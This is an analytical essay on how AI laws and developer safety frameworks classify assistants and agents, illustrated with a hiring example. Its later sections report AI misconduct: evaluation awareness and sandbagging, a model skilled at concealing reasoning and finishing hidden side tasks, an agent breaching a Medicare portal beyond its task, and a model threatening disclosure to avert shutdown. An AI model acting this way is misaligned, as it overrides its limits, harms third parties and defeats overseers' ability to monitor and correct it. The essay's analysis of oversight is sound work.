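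The company is also the only party that can easily run such an experiment, and it has little reason to keep a result like this one. It makes the first decision on whether its product is banned, without registering the product or notifying anyone, though a market surveillance authority can later disagree. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. For a large company, the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. How much proof of an effect a ban requires is still unsettled.

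These two bans would not help the 180 rejected applicants, because the ranking affects their chances but does not distort their behaviour. Article 5's effect test covers only a few kinds of effect, and unfair selection is not one of them.

### What counts as a companion

Several US states regulate chatbots that people treat as friends or partners. Their definitions don't depend on what the maker calls the product, since a company could call the same chatbot a coach or an assistant. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers a system that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user’s social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. Washington's HB 2225 uses a similar definition but doesn't mention social needs. Oregon's SB 1546 is narrower. The Washington and Oregon laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

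*Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) calls the Californian and Washington definitions capability-based and Oregon's behaviour-based. Oregon's law covers a system only if it is designed to simulate a sustained relationship by remembering earlier conversations to personalise later ones, raising emotional topics unprompted, and keeping up a dialogue about the user's personal life. All three are required, so a chatbot that remembers everything but never raises an emotional topic unprompted would fall outside Oregon's law but could fall under California's.

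A company can test most of this before release. Testers could talk with the chatbot for a week and record whether it remembers them and whether it asks about and discusses their feelings. The exceptions need different evidence. California excludes a bot that is "used only for" customer service, business operations, productivity and similar work. Read literally, the exception depends on what every user does with the product. The assistant in the hiring case is sold to businesses and would seem to qualify only until an employee started using it to talk about a divorce. Washington limits the problem by defining a user as someone interacting for personal use. But a work tool loses the state's exception if it both sustains a relationship and produces responses likely to stir the user's emotions.

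MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation* finds that neither Oregon's law nor Washington's clearly separates companions from customer-service bots that remember their users. According to an earlier column in *A view from DC*, a series from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, a company that wants its service bot to build brand loyalty may easily stray into the regulated class. Gluck expects the California and Washington definitions to capture some tutors and general assistants whose main function isn't companionship. That seems likely, and it isn't obviously a mistake, since a lonely teenager can form an attachment to a homework assistant and the laws' duties are fairly light.

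The class is only the first of several triggers. Once a chatbot is in it, particular duties begin when something happens during use:

- In California and Oregon the operator must disclose that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could think otherwise. Washington requires the notice at the start of every interaction and at least every three hours.
- If a user expresses thoughts of suicide, the operator must refer them to a crisis service.
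- Minors get reminders every three hours in California and Oregon, and every hour in Washington. In California the operator must know that the user is a minor, while in Oregon a reason to believe it is enough.

This arrangement avoids one of the difficulties in New York. The operator can determine the class by testing, and the later facts appear in conversations it already processes. An operator could still misjudge the class or ignore a sign that a user is 14. Users in all three states can sue, so a court may decide whether a system was a companion. The first cases will probably involve chatbots that their makers sold as something else.

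California's law has applied for less than a year, and its main performance data does not exist yet. From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made. This count will measure how often the safeguard operated, but not how many users in distress the system missed.

### Reach under the Digital Services Act

User numbers are much easier to establish. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines must publish their average monthly EU users every six months. Once a service reaches 45 million, the European Commission can designate it, and the service then has four months to comply. Because the Commission makes the decision, a company can't avoid designation by deciding for itself that the rules don't apply to it.

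ChatGPT's designation as a very large online search engine gave OpenAI until January 2027 to meet the additional duties. OpenAI must assess and reduce risks such as harm to minors, mental health, fundamental rights and elections, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The deadline falls about 15 months after OpenAI disclosed user numbers far above the threshold, which is slow for a test that needs only one figure.

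The 159.1 million users that OpenAI declared are users of search only. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that most people use the chat interface, which does not necessarily search the web. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and the decision does not appear to separate its functions, so it is unclear whether the ordinary chat is covered. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for including it, since OpenAI must also assess the risks of "related systems", and chat could be one because it shares a product with search.

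The answer could matter for the hiring example if the assistant were ChatGPT. An employer that pastes in 200 CVs and asks for a ranking may never trigger a web search. If the chat still counts as a related system, OpenAI would have to consider whether widespread use of this kind threatens fundamental rights, such as protection from discrimination. It would have no duty to the 180 rejected applicants as individuals, because the Act's risk duties concern large-scale harm. If the assistant came from a small company, it would have too few users to fall into the class, even if recruiters were its only customers.

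### User counts in the AI Act

The AI Act uses reach too, but only for models. The Commission can designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk even if its training used less computation than the Act's threshold. Annex XIII lists seven criteria for that decision, including the model's size, its capabilities and its number of registered end-users. Another is high impact on the EU market because of the model's reach, which the Commission presumes once a provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Annex sets no such figure for end-users.

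Reaching the 10,000 figure meets only one criterion, so it does not automatically put a model in the class. A provider does not have to report reaching it, but must notify the Commission within two weeks if its model passes the computation threshold. For a model that reaches the 10,000 figure, the duties start with the Commission's decision, which can follow an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can ask the provider for its customer numbers only if it already suspects that the model is worth examining.

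Counting business users makes sense for a model, because each may build a product that thousands of people use. But the count is only a rough guide to impact. An employer with a registered account counts as one user whether it ranks every applicant with the model or has never logged in. A software company that puts the model into a recruitment product for 5,000 employers also counts as one.

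## What do developers' safety frameworks and compute thresholds trigger on?

The AI Act's user counts measure how widely a model has spread, whereas Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind classify their models mainly by tested capability. Tested capability differs from both stated purpose and realized function, because a model may be able to help someone build a weapon even if its developer doesn't want that and nobody ever uses the ability.

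### Three companies' thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describe the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the precautions each company would then take. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels, High capability for models that could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm and Critical capability for models that could open up unprecedented new ones. Google DeepMind has "critical capability levels" and, since April 2026, lower "tracked" levels for significant but not severe harm.

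| Company | Areas with thresholds | What reaching a threshold requires | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | For known weapons: filters on requests and answers, vetted access for trusted users, a continuing search for ways around the filters, and tighter security | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer |
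| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment | At critical levels: safeguards, a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable (a "safety case"), and security for the model's files | An internal governance body |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development | Management, on the advice of an internal safety group |

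Google DeepMind explains its procedure in the most detail. Before a new frontier model's first external release, staff run "early warning evaluations", which test the model on specific harm scenarios. They give it extra tools and computing power, because outsiders may build stronger systems around the model than the company did. For each critical level, they also set a lower "alert threshold", meant to warn that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment. If a model reaches this threshold, experts judge how close it is to the critical level and the company draws up a response plan.

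A later version gets another full assessment only if it has meaningful new abilities that could undermine the case for releasing it. The formal trigger is therefore a change in the model, so if customers found a dangerous new use for an unchanged model, Google would have to learn of it through monitoring.

Reaching a threshold does not necessarily stop a release. When Google DeepMind judges the remaining risk, it may consider whether another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, in which case its own release would add less risk. Anthropic's early policy was stricter. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next level. The February 2026 version separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic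 does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It still commits to delay where necessary if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

Outsiders have little say in these decisions. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review on Substack, supports the tracked levels but criticises the reliance on internal judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that OpenAI's document gives no details of its capability tests and did not yet specify responses to Critical thresholds. Anthropic must get an outside review of its regular risk report when the public version omits important information and the report covers a "highly capable" model. But a model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic itself concludes that it has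 crossed the threshold for automated AI research.

### Thresholds that depend on use

Anthropic's table of thresholds is headed "Capability or usage threshold", and some entries depend on use. One covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have some capacity for subterfuge. The same model could fall outside this class when a shop uses it as a chatbot and inside it when an AI company uses it to help train its successor.

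Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers both a model's abilities and its effects. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic would also treat the threshold as crossed if it observed or expected AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automation. In its worked example, training compute and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, for a ninefold gain. Progress at twice that rate would fit two years' gains into one, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold. Google DeepMind has a similar pair of levels, one for a model that can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, and one for a model that Google has used to speed up AI progress substantially.

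These use-based thresholds are practical because the AI company is both provider and deployer, so it can study its own staff and results. In the hiring case, the provider can't see whom the employer interviews. Google DeepMind also says its own progress is good evidence of what its models can contribute, because it doesn't expect other groups to put much more effort into AI research than it does.

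Even so, the company and its critics can disagree about what the evidence shows. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to Anthropic's decision in November that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for automated research. He cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9 and possibly as much as 3. That is close to a doubling, but the threshold requires a doubling in the pace of progress in AI capabilities, which METR's estimate may not measure. Anthropic warns in its policy that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double that pace. In February, Anthropic (2026) had already conceded in its log of policy updates that ruling out an earlier version of this threshold was becoming harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would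 like".

### Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), released with Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Under the policy, this means that a well-funded team could use the model instead of recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic revised the CB-2 definition in May 2026 to better match the danger it had in mind, so a company can change a threshold as well as decide which models cross it.

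In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 placed the model at CB-1 but not CB-2. Its results differed only modestly from those of Mythos 5.1, and it still had several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in that model. Anthropic nevertheless released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards it already used for Fable. This makes the classification less important, because the policy's main requirement at CB-2 is to extend the existing protections to more kinds of use.

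For Mythos 5.2, teams that included experts worked with the model on scenarios involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and rare earths, and graders scored their reports. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, 13 of 16 participants in the first scenario and 14 of 16 in the second said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work and cited literature that was only superficially relevant. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at literature review and computation but poor at judging which technical details mattered.

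These findings are consistent with staying below CB-2, since a fast assistant with poor judgement does not replace a leading specialist. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks what higher number would have changed it, and he doubts that the method would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance. The time saved nearly doubled between the two models without changing the class, and Anthropic defines its threshold in words, with no score that determines whether a model has crossed it.

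MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment, finds that the decision on the previous model, Mythos 5.1, depended mostly on exercises with people, in which the model failed to supply strategic judgement and expert-level ideas. Such exercises are closer to real use than a multiple-choice test, but they are slow and their results depend on who takes part. Anthropic said it held the Mythos 5.1 decision "with some uncertainty".

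### What evidence after release can change

All three companies allow for new evidence after release. Google DeepMind may revise its risk assessments, safety cases and safeguards based on monitoring and incidents. OpenAI can reopen an assessment when new data appears, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering all its publicly released models and some internal ones. In practice, new evidence has mostly led to changes in safeguards and access, while the class has stayed the same.

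Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because skilled attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. The filters also stopped many harmless requests. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut the blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce these false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. This changed how Anthropic controlled the model's biology ability without making the model less capable.

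In September, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. Their use of the models determined whether they kept access, but it didn't need to affect the model's class, since CB-1 already assumes that the model could help.

Anthropic also sells a single model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), everyone can use Fable 5.2, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical or cybersecurity work can apply for Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards in those areas. The two have identical capabilities, but access to Mythos 5.2 depends on a purpose that the applicant states and Anthropic checks. A stated purpose matters here too, but it comes from the customer, who knows more about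 the intended use than the provider does. Under a similar scheme for the hiring assistant, employers would apply for a version that ranks candidates and explain how they would use it.

### Does a high test score become real help?

Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied whether AI help improved laboratory work, something computer-based tests can't show directly. Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The novices attempted tasks that together represented part of the process of building a virus from genetic material.

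Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The single task most favourable to AI was growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded and 55% of the other group did, a difference just short of statistical significance. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So models that did very well on written biology tests gave novices at most modest help with lab work.

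The trial is weak evidence that AI help makes no difference. So few people in either group finished that the trial would probably have missed even a true doubling of the completion rate. It also can't settle the CB-2 question, because the participants were novices and CB-2 concerns well-funded teams that lack a rare specialist. Most importantly, it tested models from mid-2025. The results appeared in February 2026, and much stronger models have come out since.

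Its design is still better than the Mythos 5.2 exercise for measuring how much a model helps, because it had a comparison group. When 13 of 16 people say they could not have done a task without a model, they are estimating what would have happened without it. Some of the novices in the AI group would presumably have said the same about growing cells, though more than half of the group without AI managed it. But such a trial takes months, and a developer that waited for one before each release would be classifying a model it was about to replace.

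### Compute thresholds and the Code of Practice

The EU measures ability more indirectly. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. These criteria are only indicative. A model trained with ten times as much computation is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, because its abilities are too narrow. A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. An employer that fine-tuned the assistant on its past hiring decisions would use a tiny fraction of that.

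The systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ operations is 100 times higher. It is a proxy for the Act's test of whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can reject the argument. After the Commission designates a model, its provider can request a reassessment after six months if it has new and detailed reasons. Evidence from deployment could in principle support such a request, so a model's classification is not strictly permanent.

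The figure is easy to check but increasingly imprecise. Developers learn to train equally good models with less computation, so a fixed number will miss some capable models. The figure also largely excludes computation used at inference, though more of it can make the same model perform much better. For these reasons, the Act allows the Commission to change the thresholds.

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Providers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives the details, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act focuses relatively little on malicious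 misuse, while the Code requires extensive measures against it.

Signatories to the Code must also monitor their models after release. The Code suggests collecting user feedback, offering bounties for finding flaws, watching public forums and code repositories for signs of misuse, and analysing usage records in ways that protect privacy. Providers must give independent evaluators access to their models to support this work, and must update their risk report if what they learn undermines its conclusions. Once a provider learns that its model may have been involved in an incident, it has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days to report a death.

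This duty does require providers to look at use, but only for systemic risks. The Code lists four that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also tells providers to consider others, including risks to fundamental rights, so a company could decide that widespread discrimination in hiring is a systemic risk. One employer's ranking of 200 applicants would not qualify, and the monitoring rules would not move the assistant into the Act's high-risk class.

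### Uses nobody tested

A capability test can detect only the abilities that someone thought to look for, and developers disagree about which abilities to include. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework and handles it through rules for users, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind kept a level for harmful manipulation but calls it exploratory. A very persuasive model could therefore reach a threshold in Google DeepMind's framework that OpenAI's framework lacks.

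Testing is difficult even when a company has set a threshold. Anthropic had a version of Mythos 5.1 without safety training run a simulated covert influence campaign. The model scored within the range associated with one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the targets were simulated people and the test no longer distinguished between strong models. Records of how people responded to real campaigns would be better evidence, but they would exist only after the harm had begun.

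The developers reply, in part, that they never meant these frameworks to cover everything. Anthropic's policy covers catastrophic risks, while its usage rules and research on social effects deal with others. Google DeepMind continues to look for new areas of severe risk, and OpenAI keeps a list of less understood dangers for which it is still developing tests. Anthropic also says it can't specify far in advance which evaluations will be decisive, and now relies on broader arguments about safety. This lets the company consider unexpected evidence but gives it more discretion over its conclusions.

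### Models that recognise a test

Another weakness is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Given one example of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have rated the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for a human baseline. Those models are now old. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) says its analysis is limited by the possibility that models recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

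A capability test, such as a set of biology questions, still gives an accurate score if the model recognizes it as a test but answers as well as it can. The danger is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could, perhaps because a high score would bring restrictions. Tests of conduct are more vulnerable, since a model that behaves well only when observed would pass them. An auditor who gave the hiring assistant 200 invented CVs could face the same problem if the model treated obviously artificial applicants more evenly than real ones.

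Developers use several checks to avoid underestimating what a model can do. Anthropic tests versions of its models without safeguards, so that a refusal doesn't hide an ability, and examines models' internal activity to help judge how far to trust its results. It also monitors how its own staff use new models before release, because this use gives the models fewer obvious signs of a test. This monitoring found no sandbagging by Mythos 5.1. But the model's system card also reports that it was among the best Anthropic had tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks undetected. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, so the absence of observed sandbagging is less reassuring than it would be for a weaker model.

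## What changes when the system is an agent?

An employer who pastes 200 CVs into an assistant and asks for a ranking has chosen to use it for hiring. With an agent, the employer may choose only the goal. Suppose the same software company also sells an office agent that can read email, open files, edit spreadsheets, book meetings and send messages. Its documents describe help with office work, and its terms forbid use in hiring. A manager types "fill the vacancy" and turns to other work. Over the next three weeks, the agent writes an advert, collects 200 applications, scores each out of 100 and books interviews with the top 20, although nobody asked it to score applicants.

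### A purpose that forms during the work

An agent works in a loop. Its model receives a goal, takes a step with one of its tools, reads the result and picks the next step. What the agent does therefore depends on the user's goal, the tools someone has connected and what it finds along the way, even though the provider's documents stay the same. If only six people had applied, the agent might have invited all six without evaluating anyone. If the manager had not connected the mailbox, the agent could only have written the advert.

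An agent's setting also affects what it does. After Anthropic's vending-machine experiment lost money, the company repeated it with better models and oversight tools, and results in its own offices improved substantially. Gardhouse and colleagues recount that at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, the same system, still meant to run a vending machine, lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

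The instruction "Fill the vacancy" mentions hiring, so a lawyer could argue that the employer gave the agent a hiring purpose and became its provider under Article 25. A vaguer instruction removes that argument. Suppose a manager tells the agent to clear an overflowing inbox, and the agent finds 200 applications, rates 150 as weak and archives them. Those 150 people have lost their chance at the job, although neither the software company nor the manager ever stated a hiring purpose.

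The AI Act's concept of reasonably foreseeable misuse fits this case badly. The manager did not misuse the agent in any ordinary sense, since the company sells it for work like clearing an inbox. The harmful step came from the company's own product. If its agent evaluates applicants unprompted, a company would struggle to blame its customers for breaking a ban on using the agent for hiring. But unless the agent is classified as high-risk, the high-risk rules do not require the company to look for such steps.

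### The draft rule on linked systems

The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 deal with part of this problem. Under paragraph 75, several AI systems count as one if their combined purpose or joint results materially influence a decision about a person. The Commission wants to stop companies from avoiding the high-risk class by splitting up a product. A vendor could, for example, divide a ranking tool into one module that extracts each applicant's years of experience, another that counts matching skills, and a third that adds the two numbers and sorts the list. The vendor could claim an exemption for each module on the grounds that its task is narrow or preparatory, although together the modules rank people. Paragraph 75 removes the exemptions in such a case. It also covers agents, provided that their linked actions together serve "an intended high-risk purpose".

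Paragraph 76 makes an exception for parts that are "genuinely separable". A procedural or preparatory function can keep its exemption if it does not structure or feed results that materially influence an individual case. A separable function is outside the high-risk class altogether if it was put into service independently and contributes nothing to the high-risk purpose.

Suppose a company openly sells an agent for filling vacancies and builds it from separate AI modules. Together with the Commission's examples for recruitment, the draft rules would probably give these results:

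| Step | Sold as a separate product | As a module of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the advert from tasks and qualifications that a recruiter supplied | Exempt | Probably exempt |
| Writes the advert and chooses the required qualifications | High-risk | Part of the high-risk system |
| Copies details from 200 CVs into a table | Exempt | Part of the high-risk system, because the table feeds the scores |
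| Scores the applicants and picks 20 | High-risk | Part of the high-risk system |
| Books the 20 interviews | Exempt | Probably exempt, because the selection is over |

The second row means an agent can do high-risk work before any application arrives. If the agent asks for a degree the job does not need, some people will never apply, so they will not appear in any scores.

This agent would stay in the high-risk class even if the manager had to approve each step, including sending the invitations. Under paragraph 70, human involvement has no effect on whether a system's purpose is on the Act's list.

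The office agent is harder to classify as high-risk because paragraph 75 depends on an *intended* high-risk purpose. Under paragraph 77, a system whose provider intends none of the listed uses "cannot be classified as high-risk" through the list. If the company's materials consistently exclude hiring, as paragraph 12 requires, the agent's steps serve no intended high-risk purpose, even though they add up to a complete hiring process. Paragraph 75 stops a company from hiding a purpose among components, but it does not cover a purpose that appears only in use. There may also be nothing to combine, since one model often performs every step in an office agent and many of its tools, such as the calendar, are ordinary software.

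The rule still settles a question about agents that companies assemble from several AI products. Horion, a lawyer quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, calls it "a particularly helpful signal" as such systems become more common.

### A supplier inside someone else's agent

BSA, the business software association, objects that the rule would classify suppliers by other companies' choices. It points to paragraph 90, under which an exempt system loses its exemption when it is part of a complex system that materially influences a decision in a high-risk area. The paragraph then extends this to systems that are part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", with no condition about influence. Taken literally, this means an exempt tool loses its exemption as soon as someone connects it to an agent. The drafting may just be careless, since the paragraph also cites paragraph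 72, on the difference between people and companies, evidently in place of paragraph 75.

Suppose a small firm sells recruiters a program that copies details from CVs into a table. It documents its exemption, registers the program and starts selling it in January. In March a customer connects the program to another company's ranking agent. On BSA's reading, the small firm now has the duties of a high-risk provider because of a decision it did not make and may not know about. This would also conflict with the Act's timing, because a provider has to classify its system before putting it on the market. BSA argues that Article 25 already gives the duties to whoever puts a low-risk system to a high-risk use, and that dividing those duties would leave regulators and users unsure who is accountable.

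The objection is sound for this firm, but BSA overstates it by claiming that the draft covers "any AI system" that others combine with high-risk tools. Only a system whose intended purpose is on the Act's list needs an exemption. The maker of a general file converter never needed one, so paragraph 90 does not affect it. Paragraph 75 also classifies the combined system without naming its provider, who would most naturally be the company that combined the parts. The small firm would then owe that company information and technical help, but would not have to assess the ranking agent. One sentence in the final guidelines could confirm this.

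BSA's complaint about vague wording is harder to answer. BSA calls "genuinely separable" unworkable and warns that "material influence" could extend to a whole business process. Even the booking module is a doubtful case. If it gives the highest scorers the earliest interviews and the manager hires the first good candidate, the interview order affects who gets the job.

### Can anyone list in advance what an agent will do?

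Much of the legal disagreement about agents is over whether developers can foresee what an agent will do. Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that developers cannot foresee the individual steps, because an agent generates its own path to a goal. They compare how 11 laws and policy frameworks define agents, and call the AI Act's reliance on a static intended purpose its "foundational flaw". They argue that an agent is limited by its system prompt (the standing instructions its developer writes) and the tools it has permission to use. They want regulation to address those engineering decisions, including whether the agent runs in a closed environment.

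This overstates how unpredictable agents are. The office agent's exact steps may vary, but scoring is one of the first things one would expect from an agent with 200 applications and room for 20 interviews. Osmond and Jego also argue that the Act's separation of provider and deployer breaks down when a deployer takes an openly available model, builds a loop around it and connects a live database. The Act covers that example, because a company that develops a system for its own use is the system's provider. Their point applies better to the manager, who developed nothing yet determined much of what the agent could do by switching on access to a mailbox and a calendar.

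Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, are more optimistic about applying the existing law. They sort agents into nine groups by what they do, and find that agents with the same design can be subject to very different duties. An agent that screens CVs is high-risk, while one that summarises meetings is subject only to transparency duties. They look mainly at the area in which an agent works, its external actions and whose rights those actions affect. They hold that an agent that screens or ranks candidates is on the Act's high-risk list however its provider describes the technology. That is right for a recruitment agent sold under a vaguer name, but it does not settle how to classify a general agent whose provider consistently excludes hiring.

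Nannini and colleagues write that a company selling a general agent platform can either restrict the platform's intended purpose, by contract and by technical means, or design it for the strictest class the company can foresee. In either case, they consider the company's basic task to be making an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people.

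For the office agent, the inventory would list reading email, opening files, editing spreadsheets, booking meetings and sending messages. The affected people would be anyone who writes to the employer. Scoring applicants might not appear, because the model can do it without any external action. Limits on permissions can miss scoring for the same reason. Nannini and colleagues mention an email agent that should be able to read messages but not send or delete them. Such a limit would stop the office agent from archiving applications or inviting candidates, but the agent could still rank the candidates and the manager could still act on the ranking.

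The employer could fill the gap, since it knows that applications arrive in that mailbox. This supports Gardhouse and colleagues, who argue that model providers have more technical expertise but deployers understand the setting better, so risk management has to continue after release. They criticise rules that treat an agent as a finished product with fixed boundaries, and doubt that occasional checks by regulators are enough. But a company can start on the inventory without waiting for the law to change.

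Gardhouse and colleagues also consider it unsettled whether authorities may look beyond a provider's stated intent to how people actually use an agent, and they welcome the draft guidelines as a clarification. The draft helps little on this point, because it treats actual use as neither necessary (paragraph 78) nor sufficient (paragraph 77) for classifying a system as high-risk.

Another difficulty is that an agent can change over time. Suppose the office agent remembers that the manager always interviews the top five, and by summer it shows only five names. Under the Act, a change the provider did not plan for in its original assessment can count as a "substantial modification", which requires a new assessment if the system is high-risk. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

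The European Commission's question-and-answer page *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* describes the Commission's views on agents as "only preliminary at this stage". It notes that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive when the Commission designates a model as posing systemic risk. The rules for models can therefore take account of agency directly, while the rules for systems still start from what the provider intends.

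### Agents that left their assigned task

The office agent reached its goal by an obvious route, but in 2026 an OpenAI research model took one that its developer had not authorised.

On 18 June the model entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It was working on a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post that draws on press reports and OpenAI's own account, says the model made the server run instructions sent through the public reporting interface, without an account or password. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that the model opened public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes'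 *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, described three other government systems as possibly compromised, and Bot Mutiny later counted those three as reached along with the Medicare portal.

OpenAI discovered the access in mid-August, about eight weeks after it happened, when another incident led the company to review earlier training and evaluation runs. It told the Australian government almost four weeks later, in a 10 September email to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, contacted OpenAI for details 12 days later. OpenAI has said it wanted to complete its investigation before giving a detailed account, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

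An agent can also go wrong while pursuing its assigned goal. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic gave Claude access to a simulated company's email and a broad goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. The emails showed that the company's leaders planned to shut Claude down. Claude reasoned that it could not advance the goal while offline, and threatened to disclose unrelated personal information unless they cancelled the shutdown. Gardhouse and colleagues attribute this to a failure to respect limits on how to pursue a goal, not to a lack of ability.

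The Medicare case is a problem for the idea that an agent's tools define its purpose. Permission to fetch public reports sounds harmless, but the agent used public access to reach files that were not public. Osmond and Jego's remedy handles this case better than their theory does, because an agent in a properly closed environment could not have reached the portal.

A stricter legal class would probably have made little difference to the Medicare breach. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions, and it is unclear how that distinction applies to an agent that reaches a real website during a test. A single case that OpenAI found in its own records and disclosed also cannot show how common such behaviour is. It is better evidence of how long unexpected behaviour can go unnoticed. OpenAI presumably had the records from June onwards,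 but found the breach only when something else prompted it to look. An agent that quietly scores applicants is even less likely to prompt a review, because its work does not look like an intrusion.

### Who would notice that the agent was hiring?

Under a law based on realized function, the office agent would count as a hiring tool because it chose whom to interview, even though the provider forbade using it for hiring and the manager never mentioned scores. Someone would still have to establish that the agent made that choice, which is harder to do with agents than with chat assistants.

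Suppose the office agent runs on another company's model and uses a mailbox, job site and calendar from three other suppliers. The job site receives one advert, the email company can see 200 incoming messages and 20 replies, and the calendar company can see 20 meetings. The model company processes the text of the CVs and the scores, but may not know what the agent did with them. The agent's provider may have a record of the agent's steps without knowing whether the vacancy was real. The manager sees a full calendar. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many hands" problem, and argue that requiring providers to disclose information does not solve it.

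The individual steps are also ambiguous. An agent opens the 41st CV with the same instruction whether it is scoring the applicant, checking for a missing certificate or counting applications for a monthly report. If records of these tool calls showed 200 opened files followed by 20 invitations, an investigator could reasonably infer a selection, but only after the invitations had gone out. In the case of the overflowing inbox, the records would show no invitations, only 150 archived messages among thousands of others.

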